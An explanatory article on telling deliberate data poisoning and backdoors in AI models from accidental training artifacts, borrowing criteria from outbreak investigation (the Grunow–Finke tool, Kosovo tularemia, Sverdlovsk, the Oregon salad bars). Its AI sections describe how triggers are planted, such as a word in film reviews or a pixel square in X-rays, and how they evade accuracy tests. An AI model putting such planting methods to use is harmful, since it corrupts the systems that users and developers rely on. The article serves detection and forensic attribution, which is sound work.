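# Telling deliberate poisoning from training accidents in AI models with the criteria of outbreak investigation

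## What an investigator is trying to find out

An AI model learns its behaviour from training data, and sometimes it learns something harmful that its developer didn't want. The cause may be an attack, in which someone placed or altered data to make the model misbehave, or an accident in how people collected the data or ran the training. Both can produce much the same behaviour, so the people responding may not know which occurred. Epidemiologists face a similar problem with disease outbreaks, and some have published criteria for judging whether an outbreak was deliberate, among them the Grunow–Finke tool, a scoring sheet from 2002.

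For example, Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, trained a standard image-recognition network to sort photographs of skin lesions from a public archive, the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), into benign and malignant. Of the 19,298 benign images, 8,973 (46%) showed a coloured patch (a colour calibration chart) near the lesion, while none of the 2,506 malignant images did. The network learned, in part, that a patch means a benign lesion. When the researchers inserted patches into 361 test images of malignant lesions, misdiagnoses rose significantly. A patient with melanoma whose photograph included a patch could be wrongly told that the lesion is benign.

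*Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (2025) explains that the archive pools images from independent groups. The patches got in by accident, from a study of moles in children whose researchers had placed them next to benign lesions. But a saboteur could have produced the same fault by adding patched benign images to the archive. In *Explainability Matters*, Nwadike, Miyawaki and colleagues (2021) deliberately planted a comparable fault, as an experiment on chest X-rays, by putting a 3×3-pixel square into some of the training images. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the planted behaviour scored up to 1.00 on images with the square, while the network scored up to 0.85 on clean ones. A doctor who saw only that wrong diagnoses came and went with a small mark could not tell whether the cause was an accident or sabotage.

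### How a model comes to depend on a feature

In the simplest kind of training, a developer supplies examples with correct answers, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce its errors on them. Any feature that helps predict the answer reduces the errors, even if it is irrelevant to the task. *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2023) gives two examples from text. In datasets for judging whether one sentence contradicts another, words such as "nobody" and "never" appear with the label "contradiction" so often that models give that label to any input containing them. In a poisoned set of film reviews, an attacker adds the word "mb" to favourable reviews and labels them negative, and the model learns that "mb" means negative through the same training process that links "nobody" with contradiction.

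He and colleagues measure the strength of such a link with a z-score:

z = (p̂ − p) / √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here p̂ is the share of examples with the feature that carry a given label, n is the number of examples with the feature, and p is the label's share in the whole dataset, which is the share expected if the feature had no bearing on the label. Words that an attacker has tied to a label get very high scores, and so does the coloured patch. About 88.5% of Nauta and colleagues' images are benign, against 100% of the 8,973 with patches, which gives a z-score of about 34. A high score shows that the dataset is lopsided but not how it became so.

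*Data poisoning* means deliberately adding or altering training data so that a model learns something its developer did not want. A *trigger* is a word, image patch or other feature that sets off a behaviour, whether or not anyone planted that behaviour. A *backdoor* is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. A *spurious correlation* is a link between a feature and an answer that holds in the training data but not in the world. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, define it as a non-causal correlation that changes between the training data and the test data. A *training artifact* is any unwanted behaviour that the data or the training process produced without anyone intending it. The classifier's reliance on patches is a training artifact caused by a spurious correlation.

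Ordinary accuracy tests are poor at detecting either kind of fault. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), backdoors planted in simple image classifiers worked in 97% to 100% of triggered tests, while accuracy on clean images fell by at most 3.3 percentage points. The coloured patches even raise measured accuracy, as long as the test images come from the same archive.

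The terms "poisoning" and "backdoor" both imply an adversary. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the terminology of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines data poisoning as an attack by an adversary who controls part of the training data, and backdoor poisoning as one that produces a behaviour the adversary chose. It excludes flaws that cause failures without an adversary, which is reasonable in a guide to attacks. But an investigator who writes "we found a backdoor" in the first notes on an incident is claiming that somebody planted it, usually before anyone has checked. Writing "we found a trigger" instead limits the claim to what tests can show.

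### Four questions that run together

Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, write that after an incident someone has to reconstruct what the system did, why it did so, and who or what is responsible. Responsibility covers two matters that are better kept apart, which makes four questions:

1. What is the behaviour?
2. Which data or training step caused it?
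3. Who supplied that cause?
4. What did they mean by it?

Experiments on the finished model can answer the question about behaviour. Nauta and colleagues inserted and removed patches and saw the predictions change, but such a change does not explain why the model responds to the patch. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe an invented case in which a financial firm's AI assistant begins to steer clients towards a fraudulent product. The cause could be poisoned training data, a corrupted entry in the assistant's document store, instructions smuggled into its input, an update to the model, or a weak check on transactions. They also want investigators to keep open the null hypothesis that a model working as built produced the harm without any attack. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government programme on planted backdoors, similarly warns that a detector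 may flag a clean model because of natural vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses in unpoisoned models that an input can trigger much as it would a backdoor.

Finding the cause can be hard even when the investigator has the training data. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, conclude that nobody can reliably infer what a model learns by examining its training examples one at a time. The skin images are a simple example. There is nothing wrong with a photograph of a harmless mole that has a patch beside it and the label "benign". The problem is that patches appear in 46% of the benign images and none of the malignant ones. It is not obvious whether to attribute this to the researchers who used the patches, the groups whose malignant images had none, the archive that pooled the images, or the developer who trained on the result. In the invented financial case, the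 model's provider traces the steering to particular training examples with high confidence, but that finding alone does not show who was responsible.

An outbreak investigation follows much the same sequence. *Outbreak investigations*, an overview from 1998, lists ten components. Investigators define what counts as a case, confirm that the reported cases are real, establish the background rate of the disease and look for further cases. They describe who fell ill, form hypotheses about the source and test them, sample the environment, introduce control measures and inform the public. Many of these steps happen more or less at once. *Salmonella Infections*, a review from 2026, adds the traceback, in which investigators follow a suspected source to the place where contamination may have occurred. As in the AI problem, investigators work back from the harm to its cause, and that cause often occurs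 without an attacker. *Converging and emerging threats to health security* points out that people catch anthrax more often from infected animal carcasses than from an attack, so its presence alone does not show whether there was an attack.

Identifying the supplier does not settle the last question, whether the harm was intended. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military facility in Sverdlovsk, killing 66 people, according to Soviet reports. Someone had removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent, nobody replaced it, and the machines ran for several hours (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026, *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*). The facility produced anthrax for weapons, but nobody meant to release it there. The evidence about a dataset is usually thinner. A contributor who mislabelled a thousand images may be a saboteur or may have misread the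 labelling guide, and the files could be identical in both cases.

In *Suspected Intentional Use Of Biologic And Toxic Agents*, a chapter of a field manual from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, Papagiotas and Shannon write that an epidemiologic investigation does not fully cover intent. They explain that establishing intent depends on attributing the act to a specific person or group, which is a job for law enforcement. A model's weights reflect its training but don't record anyone's purpose. Researchers have also proved that, without assumptions about the data, a backdoor can be indistinguishable from a natural feature. An investigator therefore has to infer purpose from the traces people leave elsewhere, such as messages, upload histories, edit logs, and signs of what a contributor knew at the time.

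### Natural, accidental and deliberate origin

Health-security policies routinely list three origins for an outbreak. *Four moral models of global health security* quotes an international framework that refers to threats "whether naturally occurring, deliberate, or accidental". *Converging and emerging threats to health security* defines a natural epidemic as one that arises without human intervention, and an unnatural one as one that follows a deliberate or accidental release.

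The definition needs some adjustment for AI, because people help make every training set. An origin can be called natural if it involved nobody's error or plan, accidental if it involved somebody's error, and deliberate if it involved somebody's plan. A training artifact can have a natural or an accidental origin, both of which are innocent. The link between "never" and "contradiction" looks natural, since people writing contradictions tend to use negations. A script that swaps two labels would be an accident. The coloured patches are a borderline case. The researchers who photographed children's moles did nothing wrong, and whether the developer made an error depends on how much checking one expects. Nauta and colleagues cite earlier work that found classifiers relying on the patches, so a developer who trains on the archive today without checking has a weaker excuse than the first one did.

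An investigator who can choose only between attack and natural causes has no good way to classify an accident. Classifying it as natural leads to the wrong response and leaves the faulty practice uncorrected. Soviet authorities blamed the Sverdlovsk deaths on contaminated meat, which led to the culling of more than 100 stray dogs and other animals, according to Dhawan and colleagues. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the accident thirteen years after the deaths.

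If investigators mistake an accident for an attack, they will look for a culprit who does not exist. In 1955, some batches of polio vaccine from Cutter Laboratories in California contained live virus because the manufacturing process had failed to inactivate it; 164 people suffered severe paralysis and 10 died. The cases clustered among people who had received Cutter's vaccine and their contacts, and paralysis typically began in the inoculated arm. This pattern is strong evidence that people caused the outbreak, but it would look much the same if someone had tampered with the vaccine.

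Nor are accidents a rare leftover category. Dhawan and colleagues count 70 reported laboratory leaks between 1901 and 2024, of which 56 led to cases in the community. Yet Radosavljevic (2021), in *Analysis of COVID-19 outbreak origin in China in 2019*, observes that two of the three methods for telling outbreaks apart have no scenario for an accident. The third method, which Radosavljevic helped to devise, has four scenarios: a natural outbreak of a known disease, a natural outbreak of a new or re-emerging one, an accidental release and a deliberate one. (The paper's own conclusion about COVID-19 is disputed, and its argument for that conclusion is weak.)

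### What depends on the answer

Some of the response is the same whether the fault was deliberate or accidental. A hospital should stop relying on the skin classifier, and its developer should repair it. Nauta and colleagues did so by replacing the patches in the training images with artificial skin and retraining, which would have made just as much sense if a saboteur had put the patches there. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) addresses backdoors and spurious correlations together. In epidemiology, *Natural outbreaks and bioterrorism* asks whether there is any interest in telling the two apart, and stresses that quick detection and response come first.

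Once the immediate harm is under control, the response depends on whether the cause was an attack or an accident. Someone who planted one trigger may have planted others, so after an attack everything from the same contributor is suspect, including data with no visible fault. After an accident, investigators check whatever else passed through the same script or labelling team. Other developers who used the data need a warning in either case, but a public announcement would also alert a suspected contributor. To prevent another accident, the developer needs to change how it collects and checks data. After an attack, it also needs to consider who could add to the data.

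Health officials have to decide whether to call the police before they know if an outbreak was deliberate. Papagiotas and Shannon warn that waiting for confirmation can lose evidence and give the perpetrators time. In their procedure, health officials and law enforcement assess an event together and class it as no threat, a possible threat or a likely threat. A possible threat is enough to start a joint investigation, and requires only information suggesting that the event might result from a crime. From then on, investigators record everyone who handles each item of evidence. Early action matters for AI developers too, because a developer who immediately deletes the bad data and retrains may fix the model but may also destroy the only copy of the evidence the police would need.

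A wrong accusation can ruin an honest contributor, and a missed attacker can go on to poison another dataset. Public health officials generally presume that an exposure was unintentional until proven otherwise. That is a sensible starting point where attacks are rare, as long as nobody later mistakes the presumption for a finding. Papagiotas and Shannon note that many officials will say an illness is "not bioterrorism" before anyone has established how people were exposed.

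## The criteria epidemiologists use

Officials in Kosovo had reason to doubt that presumption in the spring of 2000. Less than a year after the war there, hundreds of people had caught tularemia. People get the disease from infected rodents, rabbits and hares, from tick and insect bites, or from contaminated food, water and dust. The bacterium that causes it, *Francisella tularensis*, is in the top class of potential bioterrorism agents. *Epidemiology of Biowarfare and Bioterrorism*, a chapter by Dembek, Pavlin and Kortepeter in a US military textbook, reports that the head epidemiologist at the Kosovo Institute of Public Health spoke of unidentifiable ampoules and white powders near wells. Nobody could verify the reports, but they encouraged the belief that Serbian forces had used a biological weapon.

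Field investigators soon concluded that the outbreak was natural. It also became the first case for the Grunow–Finke tool.

### From suspicion to a natural explanation

*Tularemia Outbreak Investigation in Kosovo* (Reintjes, Dedushaj and colleagues, 2002) describes the field investigation. On 22 March 2000 a public health doctor in western Kosovo reported a cluster of patients with fever, sore throats and swollen lymph nodes in the neck. A laboratory in Rome confirmed tularemia on 14 April. Investigators identified more than 900 suspected cases and confirmed 327 of them with blood tests, in 21 of the 29 municipalities. Most patients were ethnic Albanians in poor farming villages, which could look like targeting. Several municipalities under Serbian authority sent no data, though the health institute in Belgrade had no reports of cases there.

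During home visits, villagers kept mentioning mice and rats, whose numbers had exploded in 1999. The investigators suspected that infected rodents had contaminated food and water. To test this, they compared 46 households that had a confirmed case with 76 neighbouring households that had none. Rodent droppings where a family stored or prepared food raised the odds of a case almost sixfold, and a water source protected against rodents cut the odds by about 80%. The study was small and its estimates are imprecise (the 95% confidence interval for the sixfold figure runs from 1.5 to 22.2), but the team also had separate evidence from the rodents. They found traces of the bacterium in striped field mice, including one from a well in the village with the first reported cases, and in 5 of 48 samples of droppings.

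The rodents multiplied because of the war. Villagers fled in the spring of 1999, during NATO's bombing and Serbian reprisals, leaving crops unharvested and food stores open. They returned to wrecked houses, damaged wells and far more mice than before. Tularemia had followed war in much the same way during the Second World War, when the Soviet Union had an outbreak of more than 100,000 cases. Although the war in Kosovo had made people suspect an attack, the conditions it created explained most of the outbreak without one. The findings do not show how the infection first reached the mice.

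### The Grunow–Finke tool

Grunow and Finke (2002), in *A procedure for differentiating between the intentional release of biological warfare agents*, note that routine epidemiological and laboratory findings often provide only indirect evidence of whether someone caused an outbreak deliberately. Their tool therefore combines many weak signs, including political ones, into a single score.

It has thirteen criteria. Two are conclusive, so either one would be enough to establish that an outbreak was deliberate: identification of the agent as a biological warfare agent, and proof that someone released it as a biological weapon. Identification must require more than finding a species on a list of potential weapons, because *F. tularensis* is on such lists and Dembek and colleagues report that neither proof existed in Kosovo.

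The other eleven criteria are non-conclusive. An investigator gives each of them 0 to 3 points, depending on how far the outbreak departs from what a natural one would look like, and multiplies the points by a fixed weight of 1, 2 or 3:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₁₁p₁₁

Here p is the number of points for a criterion and w is its weight. The weights add up to 18, so the maximum total is 3 × 18 = 54. A total of 0–17 means a deliberate release is rated "unlikely", 18–35 "doubtful", 36–50 "likely" and 51–54 "highly likely".

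Dembek and colleagues print percentages of "confidence" beside these bands, for example 67% to 94% for "likely". The percentages appear to be little more than the score as a share of the maximum 54 points (36 points is 67%). That share does not measure the probability that an attack took place, though it is easy to misread it that way.

The table lists the weights and the scores for Kosovo. Dembek and colleagues, not Grunow and Finke, assigned these scores when they applied the tool to a series of past outbreaks.

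| Criterion | What the investigator has to judge | Weight | Maximum | Kosovo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological risk | Whether anyone in the region has an agent, the means and the will to use it | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Biological threat | Whether a group that has an agent is credibly threatening to use it | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| Special aspects of the agent | Whether there are signs that someone altered it | 3 | 9 | 0 |
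| Geographic distribution | Whether the disease is out of place | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Environmental concentration | Whether the surroundings contain unusually much of the agent | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Epidemic intensity | Whether the epidemic is stronger than a natural one | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Transmission mode | Whether people caught the disease by an unusual route | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Time | Whether the outbreak came in the wrong season | 1 | 3 | 0 |
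| Unusually rapid spread | Whether it spread faster than expected | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Population limitation | Whether it struck only one group | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Clinical picture | Whether the illness took an unusual form | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | | 18 | 54 | 19 |

The biological risk and biological threat criteria concern potential attackers. An attack requires an attacker, so evidence that one exists makes an attack more plausible. This evidence can distinguish an attack from a natural outbreak only if natural outbreaks are no more common where there are potential attackers, which is not the case in wartime. Typhus, plague, cholera and dysentery have long accompanied wars, so a war zone tends to have both more enemies and more natural epidemics. The tool partly allows for this, because the investigator must consider natural hazards and the effects of conflict when scoring biological risk.

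The criterion "special aspects of the agent" has the highest weight, along with "biological threat". Deliberate alteration of the agent would be hard to explain as a natural event, although some possible signs of alteration, such as resistance to the usual antibiotics, also arise naturally. In Kosovo, nobody cultured the bacterium, because the country lacked the facilities and officials feared for the laboratory workers. Nobody could therefore tell whether anyone had altered it, and the criterion scored zero, as it would have if laboratory tests had found no alteration.

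A disease found far from its usual range may have been released deliberately, but travel, trade or migrating animals may also have brought it there. The tularemia outbreak in Kosovo received all three points for geographic distribution. Reintjes and colleagues found no earlier report of the disease in Kosovo's records back to 1946, while Dembek and colleagues date the last report before the outbreak to 1974. But tularemia occurred elsewhere in the Balkans, and animals in Kosovo could have carried it during the years without reports.

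High environmental concentration is suspicious when no natural source could have produced so much of the agent. In Kosovo, a high concentration was inferred from the patients, almost all of whom had the form of tularemia that affects the throat, which suggests that they had swallowed many bacteria. Tests found none of the bacteria in drinking water or soil but found traces in rodents.

The remaining criteria compare the epidemic with the known natural course of the disease. An epidemic tends to be more intense and to spread faster when many people are exposed to a source at once than when it spreads through animals. In Kosovo, tularemia appeared across almost the whole Albanian-inhabited territory within a short time. An unusual route of transmission suggests that people have interfered with the normal one, but Dembek and colleagues note that a natural-looking epidemic does not by itself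 rule out an attack.

Season matters because many diseases follow the yearly cycle of the animals and insects that carry them. The Kosovo epidemic began in October, peaked in January and ended in May, which is typical of tularemia in Europe. Whether the disease is limited to one population matters because attackers may warn or protect their own side. There was no sign that anyone had deliberately spared the Serbian population, and poor hygiene and housing probably explain why the disease spread among ethnic Albanians. An unusual clinical picture may mean that people were exposed to the agent in an unusual way. Mumps and tuberculosis were also present in Kosovo, which made the diagnosis harder.

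Kosovo's 19 points fall in the "doubtful" band, where Grunow and Finke's own analysis also placed the outbreak. But 19 is only two points above "unlikely", and at least two of the scores are open to question. Dembek and colleagues write that there was no evidence of a biological threat in Kosovo, yet their table gives that criterion 3 points. Scoring it zero would lower the total to 16, or "unlikely". They also gave 3 points for unusual intensity and 3 for geographic distribution, both because tularemia had been absent from Kosovo before, so one fact accounts for 6 of the 19 points. They acknowledge that the exercise was subjective and that they reached the scores by consensus.

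The field investigators' best evidence for a natural origin, infected mice and contaminated food stores, has very little influence on the total score because no criterion has negative points. Such evidence can keep a score low, but it cannot reduce the points awarded for other criteria. A natural outbreak that is unusual in several ways will therefore keep a fairly high score even after investigators have found its source.

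The verbal labels also cause confusion. "Doubtful" could mean that an attack is improbable or that the question is unresolved. Germany's *A Procedure for Differentiating Between the Intentional Release of Biological Warfare Agents* (2004), a working paper for the member states of the Biological Weapons Convention, reported the Kosovo result as "unlikely", which is a different band on the tool's own scale. In *A Systematic Review of Risk Analysis Tools*, Chen, Chughtai and MacIntyre (2017) report that the tool classified the outbreak as natural. The wording makes little difference in Kosovo, where the field evidence was good, but it could matter a great deal when investigators have little evidence beyond the score.

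Kosovo was not an independent test of the tool either, because Grunow had helped to investigate the outbreak before scoring it. Chen and colleagues found five scoring systems in the literature and describe this one as the most widely used but weak at recognising real attacks.

### Eleven clues without a score

Dembek, Kortepeter and Pavlin (2007), in *Discernment between deliberate and natural infectious disease outbreaks*, took a looser approach. Their purpose was to make health officials more alert to possible attacks, and their eleven clues have no points, weights or threshold. The textbook chapter by the same three authors explains each clue:

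1. A highly unusual event with many casualties, especially one with no plausible natural explanation.
2. More illness or death than the disease normally causes.
3. A disease that is uncommon in the area, particularly if the insect or animal that normally carries it is missing.
4. A point-source outbreak, in which everyone appears to have met the source at about the same time.
5. Several epidemics at once, in different places or with different agents.
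6. Lower rates of illness among people who had protection, such as masks or filtered air.
7. Dead animals.
8. Reverse or simultaneous spread, with people falling ill before animals or at the same time.
9. An unusual form of the disease.
10. Cases clustered downwind of some point.
11. Direct evidence, such as a letter containing the agent.

To look for a point source, investigators plot the number of people who fell ill on each day. If everyone was exposed at the same time, the curve rises quickly, levels off briefly and then drops sharply. Spread from person to person produces successive waves instead. The curve is good evidence of how people were exposed, but it does little to show whether the exposure was deliberate, because an accidentally contaminated meal would produce almost the same curve as an attack.

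The clue about downwind cases was useful at Sverdlovsk, where a map of the anthrax cases helped to show that the victims had breathed in the bacterium rather than eaten it in contaminated meat. The map could not have shown whether anyone intended the release.

The two clues about animals are most useful together. Most of the germs that concern biodefence officials infect animals as well as people, so dead animals may be an early sign of either an attack or a natural epidemic. When West Nile virus reached New York City in 1999, crows and exotic birds at the Bronx Zoo died. The disease was new to the region, which is another clue on the list. But the epidemic began in birds and then moved to people, as such diseases normally do. There would have been more reason to suspect an attack if people had fallen ill first. The Grunow–Finke tool has no criterion about animals, and Chen and colleagues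 think that animal data would help to detect more attacks.

An unusual form of a disease can be a strong clue when nearly all natural cases take another form. More than 95% of anthrax cases worldwide affect the skin, so Dembek and colleagues recommend treating any case of inhaled anthrax as a possible attack until investigators establish otherwise, except perhaps in wool-mill workers. This reverses the usual presumption in public health that an outbreak is not deliberate, but only for a form of disease that very rarely occurs naturally.

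The same reasoning would have led to the wrong conclusion about an outbreak of tularemia on Martha's Vineyard, an island in Massachusetts. In the summer of 2000, 15 people there caught the disease. Eleven had the pneumonic form, which affects the lungs, and one died. Dembek and colleagues count four clues in this outbreak: a highly unusual event, unexpected severity, an uncommon disease and an unusual form of it. Investigators compared the patients with 100 other people on the island and found that those who had used a lawn mower or brush cutter in the previous two weeks were significantly more likely to be ill. The patients had probably breathed in material contaminated by infected animals. The only other known outbreak of pneumonic tularemia in the United States had been on the same island in 1978, so a doctor with local knowledge would have found this one less strange than the clues made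 it seem.

Kosovo also matched four of the clues. Without a scoring rule, an investigator cannot tell whether four is many or few, which Chen and colleagues count as a limitation. The lack of a rule may also be a safeguard, because it keeps people from mistaking a count of clues for a verdict. Dembek and colleagues say that the clues may occur in natural outbreaks but should at least make investigators more suspicious. Investigators can also mistake an attack for a natural outbreak, and the rarity of a disease alone is a poor guide to its origin. *Natural outbreaks and bioterrorism* points out that the Rajneesh sect used a fairly common kind of *Salmonella* in its Oregon attack, while recent natural outbreaks have involved Ebola, one of the agents that governments control most tightly.

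Unlike the Grunow–Finke criteria, the clues leave out politics. Apart from direct evidence, a doctor, vet or epidemiologist could notice all of them without knowing whether anyone had a motive. This makes them quicker to use, and makes investigators less likely to treat hostility towards a group as evidence against it.

### Comparing four origins

Neither the Grunow–Finke tool nor the list of clues has a separate category for accidents, so a high score or many matching clues may reflect either an accident or an attack.

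Chen and colleagues summarise three schemes that Radosavljevic, an epidemiologist at the Military Medical Academy in Belgrade, developed with others. The first, from 2009, has 23 criteria for the risk of bioterrorism, grouped under perpetrator, agent, delivery and target. The second, from 2012, lists 14 signs that investigators can check early in an outbreak, such as an atypical season or a sudden unexplained rise in deaths. Each sign scores 1 if present and 0 if not. A total of up to 4 indicates a natural epidemic, 5 to 9 a probable deliberate or accidental one, and 10 to 14 a highly probable deliberate or accidental one. The score does not separate accidents from attacks.

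The third scheme, from 2016, does try to separate them. Finke, who helped write the 2002 tool, also helped write this one. It has 33 items in four groups: 9 about the perpetrator or natural source, 5 about the pathogen, 8 about how it reached people and 11 about the population at risk. The investigator scores the items separately for each of four possible origins: two kinds of natural outbreak, an accidental release and a deliberate one. An item gets 1 if it makes that origin probable, 0 if it doesn't, and no score if it cannot apply or there are no data. For each origin, a total of 0–8 means low probability, 9–16 possible, 17–24 highly probable and 25–33 certain.

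Scoring the origins side by side is better than using a single scale of suspicion, on which an unusual sign always counts towards an attack. In the 2016 scheme, a sign that fits both an accident and an attack adds a point to each total, so it favours neither.

The items themselves are less satisfactory. All of them count equally, so the presence of the pathogen in food is worth as much as evidence of a motive. One of the items is "intention", so an investigator must already have a view about intent to score a scheme that is supposed to help decide it. Items such as motivation cannot apply to an animal, so a natural origin has fewer points available, but the score bands stay the same.

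Radosavljevic's disputed analysis of COVID-19 shows how much room these criteria leave for judgment. The outbreak scored 13 on the 14-sign list, with points for being new to the region, resisting the usual treatments and causing epidemics in several places at once. Any natural pandemic caused by a new virus would probably earn the same points, so the high score is weak evidence that people caused this one.

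Radosavljevic ruled out a deliberate attack and a natural outbreak of a known disease by argument, and scored only the two remaining explanations for COVID-19 on the 33 items. A natural outbreak of a new disease received 12 points and an accidental release 17. Six items about a perpetrator did not apply to the natural outbreak, so it could receive at most 27 points. The accidental release's 17 is the lowest score in the "highly probable" band, and one of those points is for the number of people at risk. Yet the paper says that a densely populated city like Wuhan fits a deliberate outbreak and does not fit an accidental one. Without that point, the accidental release would score 16 and drop to "possible", the same band as the natural outbreak. A method that can change its conclusion over one such item is too fragile to settle the origin of COVID-19.

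### Signs of a laboratory accident

Dhawan and colleagues instead started with outbreaks that they attribute to laboratories and looked for what these had in common. From the 70 reported leaks, they chose seven that earlier researchers had studied in detail. These were the Cutter vaccine incident, the anthrax deaths at Sverdlovsk, the return of H1N1 influenza in 1977, an epidemic of Venezuelan equine encephalitis (a mosquito-borne disease of horses and people) in 1995, escapes of the SARS virus in Asia in 2003–4, foot-and-mouth disease in England in 2007, and brucellosis in Lanzhou, China, in 2019.

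The researchers identified 33 indicators, 19 biological or epidemiological and 14 concerning institutions, governments and society. Each outbreak showed between 13 (the SARS escapes) and 19 (the Cutter incident) of them. The indicators fall under seven themes: unusual strains, unusual symptoms or patients, unusual geography, atypical patterns of spread, slow official action and communication, misinformation, and safety problems before the outbreak.

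The most telling indicator is a strain that closely resembles one from decades earlier. Viruses normally accumulate mutations as they spread, so one that reappears almost unchanged after decades was probably kept in storage. The influenza virus of 1977 closely resembled strains from 1949–50. The foot-and-mouth virus of 2007 was a strain isolated in 1967 that no longer circulated anywhere in the world. It was in use at Pirbright, the only site in the United Kingdom permitted to store foot-and-mouth virus, and the affected farms were in the same county.

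Even this indicator can be hard to interpret. The encephalitis virus of 1995 matched a strain from 1963 and was identical to one that Venezuelan laboratories used for diagnostic tests, and many investigators concluded that it had escaped from a laboratory. Between 2000 and 2003, an almost unchanged virus caused further outbreaks, far from any laboratory that worked with it and at a time when few still used the strain. If the virus can stay nearly the same for years in the wild, its lack of change before 1995 is much weaker evidence of a laboratory escape. The scientists who had proposed the laboratory origin reconsidered it. Dhawan and colleagues think the virus behind the later outbreaks had been circulating since a release in 1995, and they note that nobody has found a natural mechanism for such slow change. They still count the case among their seven confirmed accidents, which seems too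 confident.

Some of the other indicators are so broad that natural outbreaks could easily match them. The 1977 influenza counts as atypical because it spread through the Chinese province of Liaoning more slowly than the 1957 pandemic, and the 1995 encephalitis counts as atypical because it spread faster than an earlier natural epidemic. Similarly, the share of exposed people who fell ill was unusually high in Venezuela and unusually low in Lanzhou. If a departure in either direction counts, an outbreak can look suspicious on any measure by being either above or below the usual range.

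Institutional indicators are useful when the disease itself behaves normally. In the SARS escapes and in Lanzhou, many of the biological signs were missing, and the evidence came largely from the institutions involved. The first people infected in the SARS escapes were students and scientists at institutes that held the virus, and inspectors found safety problems there. Such a connection points to a particular place, which an odd epidemic curve cannot do. Slow or misleading official statements are weaker evidence, since a government may also be slow to admit a natural outbreak.

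A larger problem is that the study has no comparison group, because the researchers considered all seven outbreaks accidents. The study can therefore show that an indicator often accompanies accidents, but not that it is rare in natural outbreaks, and an investigator needs to know both. Investigators traced the Kosovo outbreak to mice, even though it involved a disease that nobody had reported there for decades, was detected late and prompted rumours about its cause.

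Dhawan and colleagues offer their criteria as a preliminary aid to forming hypotheses, not as a way to establish origin. They compare the indicators with the emergence of COVID-19 and find several that they think warrant a structured assessment. They also report that a World Health Organization advisory group still considers spread from animals the best-supported hypothesis, but cannot exclude a laboratory incident because it did not receive all the information it requested.

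## How often the outbreak criteria have been right

Researchers test such criteria by applying them to outbreaks of known origin and counting the correct answers. Sensitivity is the share of unnatural outbreaks (accidental or deliberate) that the criteria classify as unnatural, and specificity is the share of natural outbreaks that they classify as natural.

Chen and colleagues reported in 2017 that the Grunow–Finke tool correctly classified three of eight unnatural outbreaks and all three natural ones, giving it a sensitivity of 38% and a specificity of 100%. The unnatural outbreaks were anthrax in the United States in 1915, smallpox in Aralsk in the Soviet Union in 1971, anthrax in Sverdlovsk, salmonella in Oregon in 1984, anthrax in Tokyo in the 1990s, *Shigella* in Texas in 1996, the American anthrax letters of 2001 and ricin in the United States in 2003. The natural ones were West Nile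 virus in New York and tularemia in Kosovo and on Martha's Vineyard.

### What eleven outbreaks can support

Chen and colleagues conclude that the tool has high specificity and low sensitivity, but eleven outbreaks are too few to establish either. The tool caught three of eight attacks. The exact 95% confidence interval, which is the range of true rates reasonably compatible with that count, runs from about 9% to 76%.

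The tool classified all three natural outbreaks correctly, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 29% to 100% for its specificity. If its specificity were 29%, it would get all three right with a probability of 0.29³, or about 2.5%. A coin toss would get all three right one time in eight. The result therefore rules out only a tool that is wrong about more than 71% of natural outbreaks.

It is not clear that the tool did better than chance. It flagged three of the eleven outbreaks as unnatural, and all three were. But eight of the eleven were unnatural, so three outbreaks picked at random would have had a 34% chance of all being unnatural (8/11 × 7/10 × 6/9). Overall, the tool classified six of the eleven correctly, two fewer than a rule that called every outbreak unnatural.

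Chen and colleagues also list two later applications, to *E. coli* in Germany in 2011 and rabies in Taiwan in 2013, which bring the total to 8 correct out of 13. The other tools have shorter records. The table gives exact 95% intervals for the share of correct answers.

| Tool | Correct | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Grunow–Finke tool (2002) | 8 of 13 | 32% to 86% |
| Eleven clues (2007) | 4 of 6 | 22% to 96% |
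| 23 criteria (2009) | 1 of 1 | 3% to 100% |
| 14 signs (2012) | 2 of 3 | 9% to 99% |
| 33 items (2016) | 1 of 1 | 3% to 100% |

The eleven clues are counted as right four times, but they have no scoring rule, so it is unclear what "right" means here. For the 14 signs, the review reports two correct answers out of three in its table but three out of three in its text.

The 38% figure is not the share of attacks that the tool recognises, because Chen and colleagues call the eight outbreaks "actual bioterrorism attacks", but Sverdlovsk was an accident. The figure also depends on which ratings count as recognising an attack. Kosovo's rating of "doubtful" counts as a correct identification of a natural outbreak, so an attack rated "doubtful" would count as a miss, even though an investigator might well have kept looking.

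The people who scored the past outbreaks knew how each had ended. That knowledge would normally push scores towards the right answer, so five misses out of eight look worse. Investigators in the middle of an outbreak have less information and less time, and Chen and colleagues note that the tool may take too long to use in an attack with mass casualties.

### The Oregon salad bars

The best-known failure to recognise an attack was in Oregon in 1984, long before any of these tools existed. Followers of the religious leader Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh contaminated salad bars in several restaurants with *Salmonella*. Health authorities investigated and assumed the outbreak was a natural food-borne one. When a local politician suggested bioterrorism, health officials ridiculed him, according to *Converging and emerging threats to health security*. The authorities confirmed the attack only a year later,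 after disclosures from within the cult. Chen and colleagues believe nobody would ever have recognised it otherwise.

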